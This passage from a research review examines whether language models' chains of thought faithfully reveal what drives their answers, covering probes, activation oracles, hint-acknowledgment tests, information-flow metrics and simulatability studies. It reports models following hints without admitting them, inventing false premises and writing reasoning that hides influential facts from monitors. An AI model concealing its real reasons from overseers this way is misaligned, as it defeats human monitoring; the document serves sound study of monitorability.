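As a control, they removed the same number of random directions. The table shows their results for BERT's last layer. Word prediction was about 94% accurate before they removed any directions, because BERT's input included the words it was predicting.

| Property | Probe accuracy | Directions removed | Word prediction without the property | Word prediction without random directions |
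|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grammatical relation | 76.0% | 738 | 7.1% | 12.3% |
| Detailed part of speech | 89.5% | 585 | 12.3% | 56.5% |
| Broad part of speech | 92.3% | 264 | 61.9% | 89.7% |
| Type of name | 93.5% | 133 | 83.1% | 92.6% |
| Start of a phrase | 85.1% | 36 | 94.2% | 93.8% |
| End of a phrase | 83.1% | 22 | 94.3% | 93.9% |

A probe could identify where phrases start and end with far better accuracy than the 59% expected from guessing, but deleting this information did not hurt BERT's performance. BERT's final step evidently doesn't depend on it, though earlier layers may have used it. BERT does use information about parts of speech, because deleting it did much more damage than deleting random directions. The evidence for grammatical relations is weaker, because removing 738 of the 768 dimensions in BERT's activations at random was almost as harmful as deleting the information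 about those relations.

Elazar and colleagues found no correlation between how well a probe can predict a property and how much deleting that property matters. They tested only six properties, too few to establish this, but the phrase-boundary result shows that decodable information can go unused. The result depends on the task. When BERT had to predict words it couldn't see, deleting the ends of phrases lowered its accuracy from 57.7% to 56.2%, while deleting random directions lowered it to 57.3%. The method is also limited to deleting what linear probes can find, and it deletes anything correlated with that information too.

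Cox and colleagues took the difference between the average activations before "yes" and "no" answers, then added it to or subtracted it from the model's activations while the model wrote its reasoning and answer. This changed answers more often than changes of the same size in unrelated directions. Sometimes the reasoning included a made-up false premise that supported the new answer, and sometimes the reasons were correct but the conclusion didn't follow from them.

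This shows that the direction can affect the answer, but not that the model settled the answer in advance. Cox and colleagues acknowledge that they may have influenced the choice of word directly, because they kept steering while the model wrote the answer. In a reasoning model, steering had little effect, although probes could predict its answers to some extent. *Therefore I am. I Think* (Esakkiraja, Akhiyarov and colleagues, 2026) reports that steering changed reasoning models' decisions to use a tool in 7 to 79% of cases, depending on the model and benchmark. A probe could sometimes predict these decisions before the model generated its first reasoning token.

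A separate experiment by Cox and colleagues shows that even a highly predictable answer can change. On the anachronism task, probes predicted the answer almost perfectly before the reasoning began. But when the researchers replaced the reasoning with misleading text that implied the opposite answer, every model changed more than half of its answers. Without any reasoning, most models rarely changed their answers. So a model may have an answer before the reasoning begins and still rely on the reasoning text when it implies a different answer.

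The high accuracy of the probes in *Reasoning Theater* is compatible with the same behaviour. Both the probe and forced answering indicate that DeepSeek-R1 probably has a likely answer to many MMLU questions from the start. They don't show whether it has stopped considering alternatives, and testing that would require changing the reasoning or the activations. In one of the paper's examples, the probe predicts one answer to a question about Python for 37 steps, then switches when a difference between versions of the language comes up in the text.

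### Whether anything beats reading the text

In 2026, Ivanova, Tyagi and colleagues published nine tasks on the Alignment Forum for testing whether other methods can extract more information from a chain of thought than a language model that reads it. Most of the tasks concern Qwen3-32B. They compared GPT-5.2 as the reader, with or without a few worked examples, against three kinds of probe and a classifier that uses only word frequencies. On six of the nine tasks, the best of these other methods beat GPT-5.2's better result.

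One of the probes' largest advantages is in predicting whether Qwen will stop reasoning within the next 100 tokens. The researchers trained the probes on subjects other than maths, and every probe had an AUC above 0.90 on maths puzzles. GPT-5.2 predicted that Qwen would stop in at least 93% of these cases, but Qwen stopped in 50%.

The word-frequency classifier, which has no access to activations, also beat GPT-5.2 on this task. Some of the probes' advantage must therefore come from training on thousands of labelled examples, which GPT-5.2 didn't have. Comparing the probes with a text reader trained on the same examples would show what activations add.

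Another task was to detect whether Qwen had followed a hint that "a Stanford professor" favoured a certain answer. The hint was always correct, so checking the answer didn't help. The score multiplies the share of hint-following cases detected by the share of other cases correctly ruled out, so guessing gives 0.25.

| Method | Questions like those in training | New type of question |
|---|---|---|
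| GPT-5.2 without examples | 0.77 | 0.46 |
| Word-frequency classifier | 0.65 | 0.40 |
| Attention probe | 0.60 | 0.67 |

GPT-5.2 was best on familiar questions and the attention probe on new ones, but the new set had only 20 questions.

The task closest to *Reasoning Theater* is to predict how undecided the model is at a given sentence, measured by how widely its forced answers are spread over the options. On questions like those in training, an attention probe explained 42% of the variation and GPT-5.2 explained at most 25%. On four other datasets, every method typically did worse than always predicting the average. Ivanova and colleagues suggest that the methods may still detect confidence but put it on the wrong scale, because some datasets produce much more uncertainty than others.

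They also warn of a type of leakage called text inversion. Activations contain traces of earlier tokens, so if a task hides the start of the reasoning, a probe may recover that text from later activations. The probe would then beat a text reader only because it had, in effect, seen more of the text.

### Translating activations into words

A probe predicts only the property it was trained to predict. Several recent methods instead train a language model to describe activations in English. *Activation Oracles* (2025) trains a model on about a million examples to answer questions about another model's activations, which it receives as input. A natural language autoencoder, developed at Anthropic, doesn't need a question. One model turns an activation into an English description, and another tries to rebuild the activation from that description (*Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without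 Explaining*, 2026). The first model gets a higher reward the closer the rebuilt activation is to the original, so a description can earn a high reward by identifying the activation even if it doesn't explain what the activation does.

The natural baseline for all these methods is a language model that reads the original text. *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?* (2025) tested this baseline by giving the describing model the text instead of the activations. On some tasks, the activations seemed to add nothing beyond the text. In those cases, a correct description may come from text inversion, where the describing model recovers the input from the activations and answers from that.

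Bauer, De Schamphelaere and colleagues (2026) say in *Building Better Activation Oracles* that text inversion makes oracles hard to evaluate and that current oracles give vague or invented answers. Their training changes made the oracles more pleasant to use but only marginally more capable. *Committed Before Reasoning* (2026) concludes that trained probes work well for reading answers a model has settled on before reasoning, and that oracles not trained for this task mostly don't, unless the question is worded like those in their training.

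*Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) reports a more favourable result. In one test, Qwen3-8B had to identify the native language of people who had written essays in English. It received either the essay or descriptions of four to eight of its own activations from random points in the essay. The researchers tried 32 wordings of the request, and with almost every one Qwen3-8B was more accurate with the descriptions than with the essay.

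The descriptions seem to make information in the essay easier to use. Qwen3-8B's activations apparently contain signs of the writer's native language that the model doesn't use when asked directly. A version of Qwen3-8B trained to describe the essay itself would be a stricter baseline, because the describing model received training that the model reading the essay did not.

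## Predicting the answer from the reasoning alone or the prompt alone

A model whose chain of thought stops early still has the prompt, so it may give the same answer without using the reasoning it wrote. Researchers can separate the effects of the prompt and the reasoning by comparing how well the answer can be predicted from the prompt alone, the reasoning alone, and both together. If the model works out its answer in the reasoning, the reasoning alone should predict the answer almost as well as both together, and the prompt alone should do worse.

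*Faithfulness as Information Flow* (Jia, Benton and Easley, 2026) uses this comparison to define faithful reasoning. Reasoning is faithful if information from the prompt reaches the answer only through the reasoning. In the paper's example of unfaithful reasoning, a misleading hint in the prompt changes the model's answer, but the reasoning stays nearly the same and never acknowledges the hint.

### Sufficient, complete and necessary reasoning

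With P for the prompt, C for the chain of thought and A for the answer, Jia and colleagues set three requirements:

- **Sufficiency:** H(A|C), the uncertainty about the answer that remains after reading the reasoning, is low.
- **Completeness:** I(P;A|C) is close to zero, so the prompt says almost nothing more about the answer once a predictor has the reasoning.
- **Necessity:** changing C changes A.

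Sufficiency and completeness concern recovery, and necessity concerns reliance. Jia and colleagues call the three logically independent, but the first two are not, because

I(P;A|C) = H(A|C) − H(A|P,C) ≤ H(A|C)

If the reasoning alone determines the answer, the prompt has nothing left to add. Perfectly sufficient reasoning is therefore always complete.

Chains of thought typically end by stating the answer. A closing line such as "so the answer is B" makes the reasoning sufficient and complete, whatever comes before it. If the model copies its answer from that line, editing the line changes the answer, so the reasoning is also necessary. A model could therefore meet all three requirements even if it followed a hint, invented a justification for the hinted letter and wrote that letter down. The requirements can detect a hint that affects the answer without going through the reasoning, but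 they can't detect one that shaped the reasoning itself.

*Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (2026) defines completeness more strictly, requiring the reasoning to disclose every critical cause of the conclusion. Its example of a failure is a medical recommendation whose reasoning sounds plausible but omits the spurious correlation that the model relied on. Such reasoning could still be complete in Jia and colleagues' sense.

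### Masks and gradients

A language model's attention mechanism lets each token draw on the tokens before it. Jia and colleagues block some of these connections while the model produces its answer. If the answer can't draw on the prompt, the model's output probabilities give p(A|C), and if it can't draw on the reasoning, they give p(A|P). Two scores compare these with the ordinary probabilities:

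direct effect = D( p(A|P,C) ‖ p(A|C) )

necessity = D( p(A|P,C) ‖ p(A|P) )

Here D(p‖q) is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, the average of log₂(p/q) over answers drawn from p. It is zero when the two sets of probabilities are the same. Complete reasoning should have a small direct effect, and necessary reasoning should have a large necessity score.

A second pair of scores uses gradients. For each token, Jia and colleagues calculate how much a tiny change in that token's input vector changes the model's loss on its answer. The prompt's share of the total measures the direct effect, and the reasoning's share measures necessity. For sufficiency, they give the reasoning to a separate reference model and measure how uncertain that model is about the answer.

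With the prompt masked, the answer can still depend on more than the text of the reasoning, although the notation p(A|C) suggests otherwise. The model wrote its reasoning with the prompt in context, and *CASE* (Wang, Yao and colleagues, 2026) points out that masking removes only the direct connection, leaving information about the prompt in the activations at the reasoning tokens. A hint that the text never mentions could therefore affect the answer through these activations, even if its direct effect is small. Deleting the prompt and having the model reread its reasoning would remove this information.

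Wang and colleagues applied such a mask to Llama-3.1-8B, which hid the question, but not the answer choices, while the model produced its answer. Accuracy rose from 92.2% to 93.4% on ARC-Easy and fell from 86.2% to 84.4% on ARC-Challenge. Once the model had written its reasoning, it answered about as accurately without direct access to the question.

Their results for the unmodified model also show how much the way the reasoning is changed affects whether it seems necessary. On ARC-Easy, replacing the reasoning with dots changed only 4.2% of Llama's answers, but replacing it with reasoning for a different answer changed 96.2%. Llama can usually answer these questions without any reasoning, yet it follows reasoning that leads to a different answer. Keeping the reasoning and swapping the question changed 35.8% of the answers, so the model also uses the question directly.

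These scores all treat the chain of thought as a single block. Liu, Zhang and Lei (2026), in *Reasoning in Two Dimensions*, instead map which earlier steps each step logically needs. They split the information a step takes from the earlier text into the part those steps supply and a remainder, which they count as unfaithful. Answers with a larger unfaithful share tended to be more uncertain, but they weren't consistently wrong more often. Some of the remainder may be harmless, since a step can reuse notation or phrasing from earlier text that it doesn't logically need.

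### A check against admitted hints

To validate their scores, Jia and colleagues used a hint test, which adds a suggested answer to the prompt and checks whether the reasoning acknowledges it. They gave GPQA questions with hints to Qwen3-8B and a 14-billion-parameter model distilled from DeepSeek-R1, and kept the cases where the hint changed the answer. Four language models judged that the reasoning acknowledged the hint's influence in 89.4% of Qwen's cases and 54.3% of the DeepSeek model's. A valid score should therefore rate Qwen as more faithful.

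The sufficiency score and both gradient scores clearly separated the models in the right order. The divergence score for necessity also separated them clearly, but in the wrong order. Masking the reasoning had less effect on Qwen, the model that admitted using the hint more often. Jia and colleagues conclude that the divergence score is biased, but they don't identify the source of the bias.

Redundancy could explain the reversal. A model that openly reasons "the hint says B, so I'll choose B" can also read B from the prompt when the mask hides its reasoning.

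The successes are weaker evidence than they appear. With only two models, a meaningless score has an even chance of putting them in the right order. The two gradient scores are also shares of the same total, so when one is high the other tends to be low. Because both scores sum gradients over tokens, a longer chain of thought may get a larger share regardless of its content.

Divergences have another problem when the model is nearly certain of its answer. On a model trained to repair code, the direct-effect score varied strongly and irregularly with the model's certainty. Divergences depend on ratios of probabilities, and these can be enormous for answers that the model almost never gives. Suppose there are two possible answers, and the mask changes the probability of the first in one of these ways:

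| | Without the mask | With the mask | Divergence | Preferred answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nearly certain model | 99% | 99.999% | 0.085 bits | Stays the same |
| Unsure model | 60% | 45% | 0.065 bits | Changes |

The divergence is larger for the model that keeps its answer and becomes even more confident in it. Jia and colleagues therefore prefer the gradient scores, though they describe them as local estimates of sensitivity, not causal tests.

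Jia and colleagues ran a more direct test on a small Gemma model while training it on arithmetic problems. Each problem came with a professor's guess, and 75% of the guesses were right. With ordinary reinforcement learning, the model increasingly followed wrong guesses but seldom mentioned them. The researchers then altered the guess in either the prompt or the reasoning and measured how far the answer's probabilities moved. As training went on, changing the guess in the prompt came to have a larger effect than changing it in the reasoning. The test can separate the effects of the two copies only when the reasoning repeats the guess.

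### What counts as admitting a hint

The 89.4% and 54.3% figures depend on the judges as well as the models. In *Lie to Me*, Young (2026) ran 12 open-weight reasoning models on 498 questions, once without a hint and once with each of six kinds of hint. Earlier work had found that Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged influential hints 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 39%. In Young's study, acknowledgment rates ranged from 39.7% to 89.9% across models. Among hint types, rates were lowest for hints about the model's own earlier answer (35.5%) and suggestions from someone such as a professor (53.9%).

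*Measuring Faithfulness Depends on How You Measure* (Young, 2026) then compared three ways of judging the same 10,276 cases in which the model had switched to the hinted answer. The table shows how often each method found an acknowledgement of the hint.

| Judge | All cases | Suggestions from a person | Qwen3.5-27B | OLMo-3.1-32B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keyword patterns | 74.4% | 96.8% | 97.5% | 66.5% |
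| Keywords, then three language models | 82.6% | 97.3% | 98.9% | 71.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 69.7% | 53.9% | 68.3% | 81.0% |

Qwen3.5-27B ranks first of the 12 models under the second judge and seventh under Claude. OLMo-3.1-32B moves from ninth to third.

The judges disagree when, for example, the model notes that a professor suggested B, then works through the chemistry and reports reaching B that way too. The keyword judge counts this as an acknowledgement because the reasoning mentions the professor. Claude doesn't, because the model presents its conclusion as independent. Young considers both readings defensible. Claude's reading fits completeness better, because the model gave a different answer without the hint, so its claim of independence is probably false. A few of these switches may be accidental, though, because any change to a prompt can change the answer when the decision is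 close.

A different judge could also affect Jia and colleagues' check, even though their models were 35 points apart. Switching from Young's second judge to Claude moved Qwen3.5-27B from 27 points ahead of OLMo-3.1-32B to almost 13 behind, a swing of nearly 40 points.

### The most that reading the reasoning can add

A masked model is an unusual predictor because it has access to its own activations. An outside reader has only the text. Anwar and colleagues ask how well such a reader can predict a property Y of the answer, such as whether a program cheats on its tests, from the prompt and the reasoning. Let δ be the accuracy that the best possible reader of both gains over the best possible reader of the prompt alone. In the notation used above, they prove that

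0 ≤ δ ≤ √(2·I(Y;C|P))

with information in nats (1 nat is about 1.44 bits). If the reasoning adds 0.005 nats about the property, for example, reading it can raise accuracy by at most 10 percentage points.

The limit is useful only when the reasoning adds very little information. For a yes-or-no property, a reader of the prompt is right at least half of the time, so δ can't exceed 0.5 anyway. The formula reaches 0.5 when the reasoning adds 0.125 nats (0.18 bits), so above that amount the limit adds no further constraint on δ.

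Reasoning that a model needs for its answer must carry information about that answer. Anwar and colleagues show that this is necessary for a gain but doesn't guarantee one. The information divides into two parts:

I(A;C|P) = I(Y;C|P) + I(A;C|Y,P)

The first part concerns the property, and the second concerns the rest of the answer. Suppose the reasoning reveals whether a program will use a loop or recursion, but not whether it will cheat, and that choice is unrelated to cheating. Then all of the information is in the second part, and the reasoning doesn't help a reader predict whether the program will cheat.

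Even information about the property may not improve accuracy. Suppose 10% of programs cheat, and the reasoning shows that the risk is 5% in half of the cases and 15% in the other half. The reasoning then provides about 0.02 bits of information about cheating, but the best guess is still "no cheating" every time, so accuracy stays at 90%.

A real reader can also fall short of the best possible one in two ways. It may misread the reasoning and expect a different answer from the one the model goes on to give, which Anwar and colleagues call the information gap. Or it may foresee the answer but misjudge the property, for instance by not recognizing a hard-coded program as cheating. They call this elicitation error. If each is measured as an average divergence in nats, the accuracy lost is at most

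√(2 × (information gap + elicitation error))

A model that reads its own reasoning has no information gap, but it can still misjudge the property. Anwar and colleagues expect misjudgement to be the larger problem for current models.

Training a model to write less can remove information that a reader needs. In *Monitorability Is Trainable*, Anwar, Bakker and colleagues (2026) trained GPT-OSS-120B to shorten its reasoning, and then to make each chain of thought more informative about the answer that followed. A language model rated the reasoning from 0 to 4 for how much of the necessary argument it contained and how readable it was, and the score combines the two ratings.

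| Test | Score before shortening | Score after shortening | Loss recovered | Token savings kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA-Diamond | 3.794 | 3.480 | 56.3% | 80.2% |
| MMLU-Pro | 3.958 | 3.872 | 42.4% | 82.2% |
| AIME (competition maths) | 3.869 | 3.628 | 23.6% | 72.5% |

If the extra training only undid part of the shortening, and the score rose evenly with length, the last two percentages would add up to 100. They add up to about 137 on GPQA-Diamond and 125 on MMLU-Pro, but only 96 on AIME. The method therefore made reasoning more informative for its length on the first two tests but not on the third. The scores are ratings of the text, so they don't measure how well a reader could predict the model's answers.

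### An influence that necessary reasoning leaves out

Anwar and colleagues' theory covers properties that someone could determine from the prompt and the answer, but the cause of the answer isn't one of them. In 2025, Emmons and colleagues argued that the reasoning also shows this cause when the model needs it to reach the answer. They attributed earlier failures to tasks that the model could do without writing anything, so the text could be a justification for an answer it already had. If the model can't reach the answer without the text, they argued, the work has to appear there. Du and colleagues cite a rival view, that a chain of thought is best seen as an "externalized computational state" instead of a message to a reader. On that view, a model may need its chain of thought even if a reader can't learn from it how the model reached the answer.

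Bürger, Komorowski and colleagues (2026) offer a counterexample in *Chain of Thought Monitoring Can Fail Even When CoT Is Necessary*. Their main model, Qwen3-8B, received 22 facts about a patient, including sex, age and laboratory results, and chose among ten thyroid diagnoses. They counted the reasoning as necessary if the model gave the correct diagnosis a probability below 1% when it had to answer immediately. Random guessing would give 10%, so in these cases the model initially favoured a wrong diagnosis and the reasoning changed its answer.

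To measure the influence of a fact, they deleted it from the prompt and compared how often the model was right. With p₁ for the rate with the fact and p₀ for the rate without it, the excess fraction is

R = (p₁ − p₀) / p₁

or zero if the fact doesn't help. Suppose the model is right in 500 of 1,000 runs when the prompt gives the patient's sex and in 405 when it doesn't. Then R is 95/500, or 19%. At least 19% of the correct answers must have depended on the patient's sex, provided the model wouldn't otherwise have been right more often than it was without the fact.

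The true share may be higher than R. A model might use a laboratory result whenever it is available, but still be right half as often without it. R would then be 50%, although the result influenced every correct answer. The calculation also doesn't show which answers the fact influenced, so Bürger and colleagues draw conclusions only about sets of runs.

On average, R was at least 19% for the patient's sex and 24% for a statement that the patient had no "query about thyroxine use", but the reasoning almost never used either fact. On a second task, with 48 possible diseases, age and sex also influenced correct answers more often than the reasoning indicated.

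These averages cover only patients for whom the fact raised accuracy by more than 8 percentage points, so the 19% doesn't describe the task as a whole. The filter makes small estimates more reliable, and Bürger and colleagues chose the patients and measured the effect in separate runs so that chance wouldn't inflate it. For compensated hypothyroidism, the diagnosis they studied most closely, 13 patients passed the filter when the fact was sex.

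### Levels of necessity

A model may need its reasoning for one part of a task and handle another part without it. It might convert laboratory values into familiar units in the text, for instance, and take age into account only at the moment of answering. Bürger and colleagues therefore distinguish four levels:

| Level | What the model needs its reasoning for |
|---|---|
| 0 | Possibly nothing |
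| 1 | Reaching the answer |
| 2 | Taking the fact into account |
| 3.m | At least m consecutive steps of computation devoted mainly to the fact |

The results above establish level 1. To test for level 2, Bürger and colleagues took reasoning that the model had written without the fact and found the earliest point after which the model's forced answer stayed the same. At that point, they added the fact to the prompt, froze the reasoning and its activations, and measured how much the probability of the correct answer rose. The rise was about 7% of the total effect for sex and 14% for the thyroxine statement. Most of the fact's influence therefore seems to come from changing the reasoning that the model writes.

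The choice of position may make these figures too low, since a new fact can do little to change an answer the model has already settled on. The effect was larger at some points in the middle of the reasoning than at either end. When the researchers froze only the words and let the model recompute its activations, the figure for the thyroxine statement rose to 22%. Wang and colleagues warned that information from the prompt can travel this way, through activations at the reasoning tokens, without appearing in the text.

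If most of the influence does pass through the written reasoning, the model meets Jia and colleagues' requirement. It needs the text to reach its answer, and little influence passes directly from the prompt to the answer. But a reader still can't tell from the text that the patient's sex affected the answer.

One possible explanation is that sex affects how the model reads the laboratory results. In a sample about a 61-year-old man, the model called his total thyroxine of 114 normal and correctly diagnosed compensated hypothyroidism. In a sample without his sex, it called the same value "a bit low" and diagnosed primary hypothyroidism. Neither response used sex as a reason. Two samples can differ by chance, and a response without his age made the same mistake, but this pair illustrates how a fact could influence every step of an argument that never refers to it.

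Deleting a sentence also changes the wording of the prompt, which could matter for the thyroxine statement. The statement records that there is no query, so it carries little medical information, but deleting it removes one mention of thyroxine. If the wording caused the effect, nobody would expect the reasoning to mention it. Bürger and colleagues assume that any fact with a sizeable, systematic effect is a key factor in the answer, but acknowledge that such a fact could instead repeatedly tip close decisions. For sex, replacing "male" with "female" would be a cleaner test than deleting the word.

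The result also depends on what the judge counts as disclosure. Models often begin by restating the patient's details, and Bürger and colleagues' judge ignored these mentions unless the reasoning later used the fact. A keyword judge like Young's would have counted many of them. The stricter rule is right here because repeating that a patient is male doesn't show that the patient's sex affected the diagnosis. The judge agreed with human labels 93 to 95% of the time, and the researchers confirmed every negative label they checked for the reported failures. But their score has no penalty for false claims, so a model that called all 22 facts important would get a perfect score.

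The counterexample refutes the general claim that necessary reasoning reveals what influenced the answer, at least for models of this size (the largest had 31 billion parameters). It does not refute a narrower version of the claim. A model can slightly shift how it reads a blood test without any separate thought, but a complicated plan might take many steps that the model has to write out. Bürger and colleagues expect reasoning to become readable at level 3 when m is large enough, unless training has taught the model to hide it. They think Emmons and colleagues' experiments, in which readers did almost perfectly, very likely reached that level, but those experiments didn't measure it.

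## Predicting answers to related questions from a model's explanation

A chain of thought can leave out a fact that influenced the answer, as happened in the thyroid diagnoses. Researchers can test how much an explanation reveals by checking whether it helps a simulator, which can be a person or another language model, predict what the model will do in a similar case. The simulator sees a question and the model's answer, with or without the explanation, and predicts the model's answer to a slightly different question. Researchers call this counterfactual simulation, and they call a model simulatable to the extent that simulators can predict its outputs.

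For example, suppose a model diagnoses heart disease in a 65-year-old and gives the patient's age as the main reason. A simulator that reads this would probably predict a different answer for an otherwise identical 40-year-old. If the model diagnoses heart disease again, the explanation has misled the simulator.

### Explanations that give away the answer

A simpler test is to have the simulator predict the answer being explained, but explanations usually give that answer away. In *Leakage-Adjusted Simulatability*, Hase, Zhang and colleagues (2020) studied explanations for SNLI's sentence pairs and for CommonsenseQA, a multiple-choice test of common sense. One question asked what marathon runners who push themselves too hard might be prone to. The model explained that someone who runs too hard is likely to be exhausted, so a simulator can pick "exhaustion" without reading the question. Even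 explanations written by people leaked the answer about 85% of the time on CommonsenseQA and 97% of the time on SNLI.

To correct for this, Hase and colleagues trained a language model as the simulator and had it predict each answer three times: from the question alone, from the explanation alone, and from both. An explanation counts as leaking if the simulator gets the answer right from the explanation alone. The gain is the simulator's accuracy with both minus its accuracy with the question alone, and the adjusted score gives the two groups equal weight:

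adjusted score = ½ × (gain for leaking explanations + gain for non-leaking explanations)

Suppose 90 of 100 explanations leak and raise the simulator's accuracy from 70% to 100%, while the other ten lower it from 60% to 40%. The overall gain is 25 points, but the adjusted score is (30 − 20) / 2 = 5 points.

The correction can reverse which explanations score higher. On CommonsenseQA, the simulator was right 92.3% of the time with one model's explanations and 90.1% with people's explanations. After the correction, the model's explanations scored −1.3 points and people's scored 14.7. Paid workers' ratings of the explanations were most strongly associated with whether an explanation leaked the answer, so human ratings don't solve the problem.

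A weakness of the adjusted score is that it can depend heavily on a few unusual explanations. On SNLI, only about 3% of people's explanations count as non-leaking, but they determine half of the score. An explanation is in this group only if it leads the simulator to a wrong answer.

### Asking a different question

Changing the question avoids most of this leakage, because an explanation of one answer doesn't normally state the answer to a related question. In *Do Models Explain Themselves?*, Chen, Zhong and colleagues (2023) had GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 answer yes-or-no questions and explain their answers, and used the same two models to write related questions. Paid workers inferred from each explanation how the model would answer the related question, or marked that the explanation wasn't enough to tell. Precision is the share of inferred answers that matched the model's actual answers.

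In one case, GPT-4 answered that it is hard to get a bacon, lettuce and tomato sandwich in Casablanca, explaining that Morocco is a Muslim-majority country where people don't commonly eat pork. A reader would infer that pork belly is hard to find there too, but GPT-4 answered that it isn't. Precision, the share of such inferences that match the model's answers, was between 77% and 84%, depending on the model and on whether it explained itself before or after answering. Precision had almost no correlation with how plausible people found an explanation.

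The test can detect bad explanations. When Chen and colleagues made a model justify the answer it had rejected, precision fell from 83.4% to 38.2%. But a precision of 80% is hard to interpret, because the workers never predicted the answers without the explanations. They might have done nearly as well from the original question and answer alone.

World knowledge also affects the result. To show a language model how to write related questions, Chen and colleagues gave it several examples. In one, a robot answers that a bee hummingbird couldn't balance a scale with a pea on it, because the bird weighs about 2 grams and the pea about 1 gram. The related question is whether a pea could balance a dollar bill. The predicted answer is "yes", because a dollar bill also weighs about 1 gram. The robot's explanation never mentions dollar bills, so the simulator has to know their weight. If the robot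 believed that a dollar bill weighs 2 grams, it would answer "no", and the prediction would be wrong even though the robot had compared weights as it had explained.

Chen and colleagues told the workers to follow the explanation wherever it applied and to fill any gaps with their own knowledge, because checking the model on every missing fact would take too long. This rule makes the task clearer, but it also makes precision depend partly on whether the model and the simulator share the same background assumptions.

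### The gain from an explanation

In *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026) compared predictions made with and without the explanation, and used existing records instead of invented questions. They tested 18 models on 7,000 pairs of questions, 1,000 from each of seven datasets. In six datasets, each question lists a person's features and asks for a yes-or-no prediction, such as whether a patient has heart disease or an employee will soon leave. The second question in each pair is another record from the same dataset that differs in at most two features. The seventh dataset contains dilemmas about self-driving cars with failed brakes.

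Existing records rarely contain impossible combinations. When Mayne and colleagues tried an earlier method that changes one feature at a time, it produced a record of a breast cancer patient in her thirties who had gone through menopause after 40. Some of their own records don't describe real people, however, because the employee dataset is synthetic and a program generated the car dilemmas.

For each pair, the procedure was as follows:

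1. The target model answers the first question and explains its answer, in random order.
2. Five language models, the simulators, see the first question and the target's answer and predict its answer to the second question.
3. The simulators predict again, this time with the explanation as well.
4. The target model answers the second question.

A gain of a few points means more when the simulators were already accurate, so Mayne and colleagues divide it by the largest gain possible:

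normalized simulatability gain = (Acc_with − Acc_without) / (1 − Acc_without)

If explanations raise accuracy from 0.80 to 0.86, the normalized gain is 0.06 / 0.20 = 0.30, so the explanations cut the simulators' errors by a net 30%. When the baseline is very high, even a small improvement produces a large normalized gain. For example, a rise from 0.98 to 0.99 gives 0.50.

Explanations from all 18 models raised the simulators' accuracy, by 3.8 to 10.8 percentage points, with normalized gains of 11.0% to 36.5%. The table lists some of the models and the share of cases in which all five simulators were wrong even with the explanation.

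| Target model | Accuracy without explanation | Accuracy with explanation | Normalized gain | All five simulators wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 0.6B | 65.7% | 69.5% | 11.0% | 15.1% |
| Qwen 3 32B | 71.2% | 81.4% | 35.6% | 7.4% |
| Gemma 3 1B | 63.8% | 70.1% | 17.5% | 12.9% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 71.0% | 81.1% | 34.9% | 6.2% |
| GPT-5.2 | 72.5% | 82.1% | 34.7% | 7.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 74.0% | 81.4% | 28.4% | 6.4% |
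| Gemini 3 Flash | 74.6% | 82.4% | 30.8% | 5.8% |

The gain rose with model size in the Qwen family but not among the proprietary models. It averaged 42.8% on diabetes but only 6.0% on the car dilemmas, where some explanations made predictions worse. For Gemma 3 12B, the normalized gain on the dilemmas was −30.4%.

One dilemma shows how an explanation can lead to wrong predictions. A car could continue into a barrier and kill the four men inside it, or swerve and kill four women crossing on a red signal. GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5 both chose to continue, and both explained that a car shouldn't actively swerve into people. When the researchers swapped the men and the women, both models chose to swerve. All five simulators had predicted from the stated principle that the models would continue.

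Mayne and colleagues' term for the cases in the last column, "highly misleading", is too strong for some of them, because the definition requires only that all five simulators were wrong when given the explanation. The simulators may have been wrong without it too, or the target model's answer may have varied by chance, which no explanation could help them predict. To estimate the effect of chance, the researchers sampled many answers from two models and calculated the score of a perfect simulator that always predicts the most likely answer. Its normalized gain would be 77.8% for Qwen 3 32B and 91.0% for Gemma 3 27B, so most of the remaining errors have other causes.

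For the Qwen models, the explanations written for the user gave the simulators a larger gain than the raw chains of thought, even though the chains of thought were on average 5.4 times as long. The models had been prompted to include the most important factors in the explanation, which probably made those factors easier to find.

### Predicting change too often

Part of the gain comes from correcting a bias in the simulators. When the target model gave the same answer to both questions, simulators without an explanation wrongly predicted a change 17 to 39% of the time. With one, they did so 12 to 20% of the time. Mayne and colleagues rightly present this as a benefit of explanations, but a simulator could make the same correction just by predicting "no change" more often, without gaining any information about the target's reasons.

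A useful baseline would therefore be a rule that always repeats the target's first answer. This rule might well beat the simulators on the smallest Qwen model. Mayne and colleagues note that this model almost always chose the same class throughout a dataset, so repeating its first answer should usually be right, while the simulators were right only 69.5% of the time even with its explanations.

### Explanations from other models

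Any sensible explanation might help the simulator by supplying background or by tying its predictions to the original answer. To test this, Mayne and colleagues replaced each explanation with one from a model in a different family that had given the same answer. The table shows the normalized gain with each kind of explanation, averaged over up to three models per family.

| Target models | Own explanation | Another model's explanation | Difference in points |
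|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 | 34.2% | 31.2% | 3.0 |
| Gemma 3 | 35.0% | 33.2% | 1.7 |
| GPT-5 | 35.9% | 31.7% | 4.3 |
| Claude 4.5 | 30.2% | 28.0% | 2.3 |
| Gemini 3 | 32.9% | 30.2% | 2.7 |

The models' own explanations did better in every family, and Mayne and colleagues take this as evidence of "privileged self-knowledge", meaning that models have access to information about themselves that an outside observer lacks. In the table, another model's explanation gave about 88 to 95% of the gain. Since the simulators started at around 72% accuracy, the advantage of a model's own explanation is only about 0.5 to 1.2 percentage points of accuracy.

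One case from the employee dataset shows where the advantage can come from. GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 both predicted that a saleswoman would soon leave her job. GPT-5.2's explanation emphasized that she had been there for less than two years, while Claude's emphasized her low salary given her age and education. In the second record, she had a postgraduate degree and had been at the company for three to five years. GPT-5.2 now predicted that she would stay, while Claude again predicted that she would leave. All five simulators predicted each model's second answer correctly when given that model's own explanation, and incorrectly when given the other model's.

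This shows that explanations contain information specific to the model that wrote them, but the model need not have observed how it reached its answer. GPT-5.2 may have learned that new employees tend to leave. That belief would shape both its answer and anything it wrote about why people leave jobs, even if it had no access to the process behind this answer.

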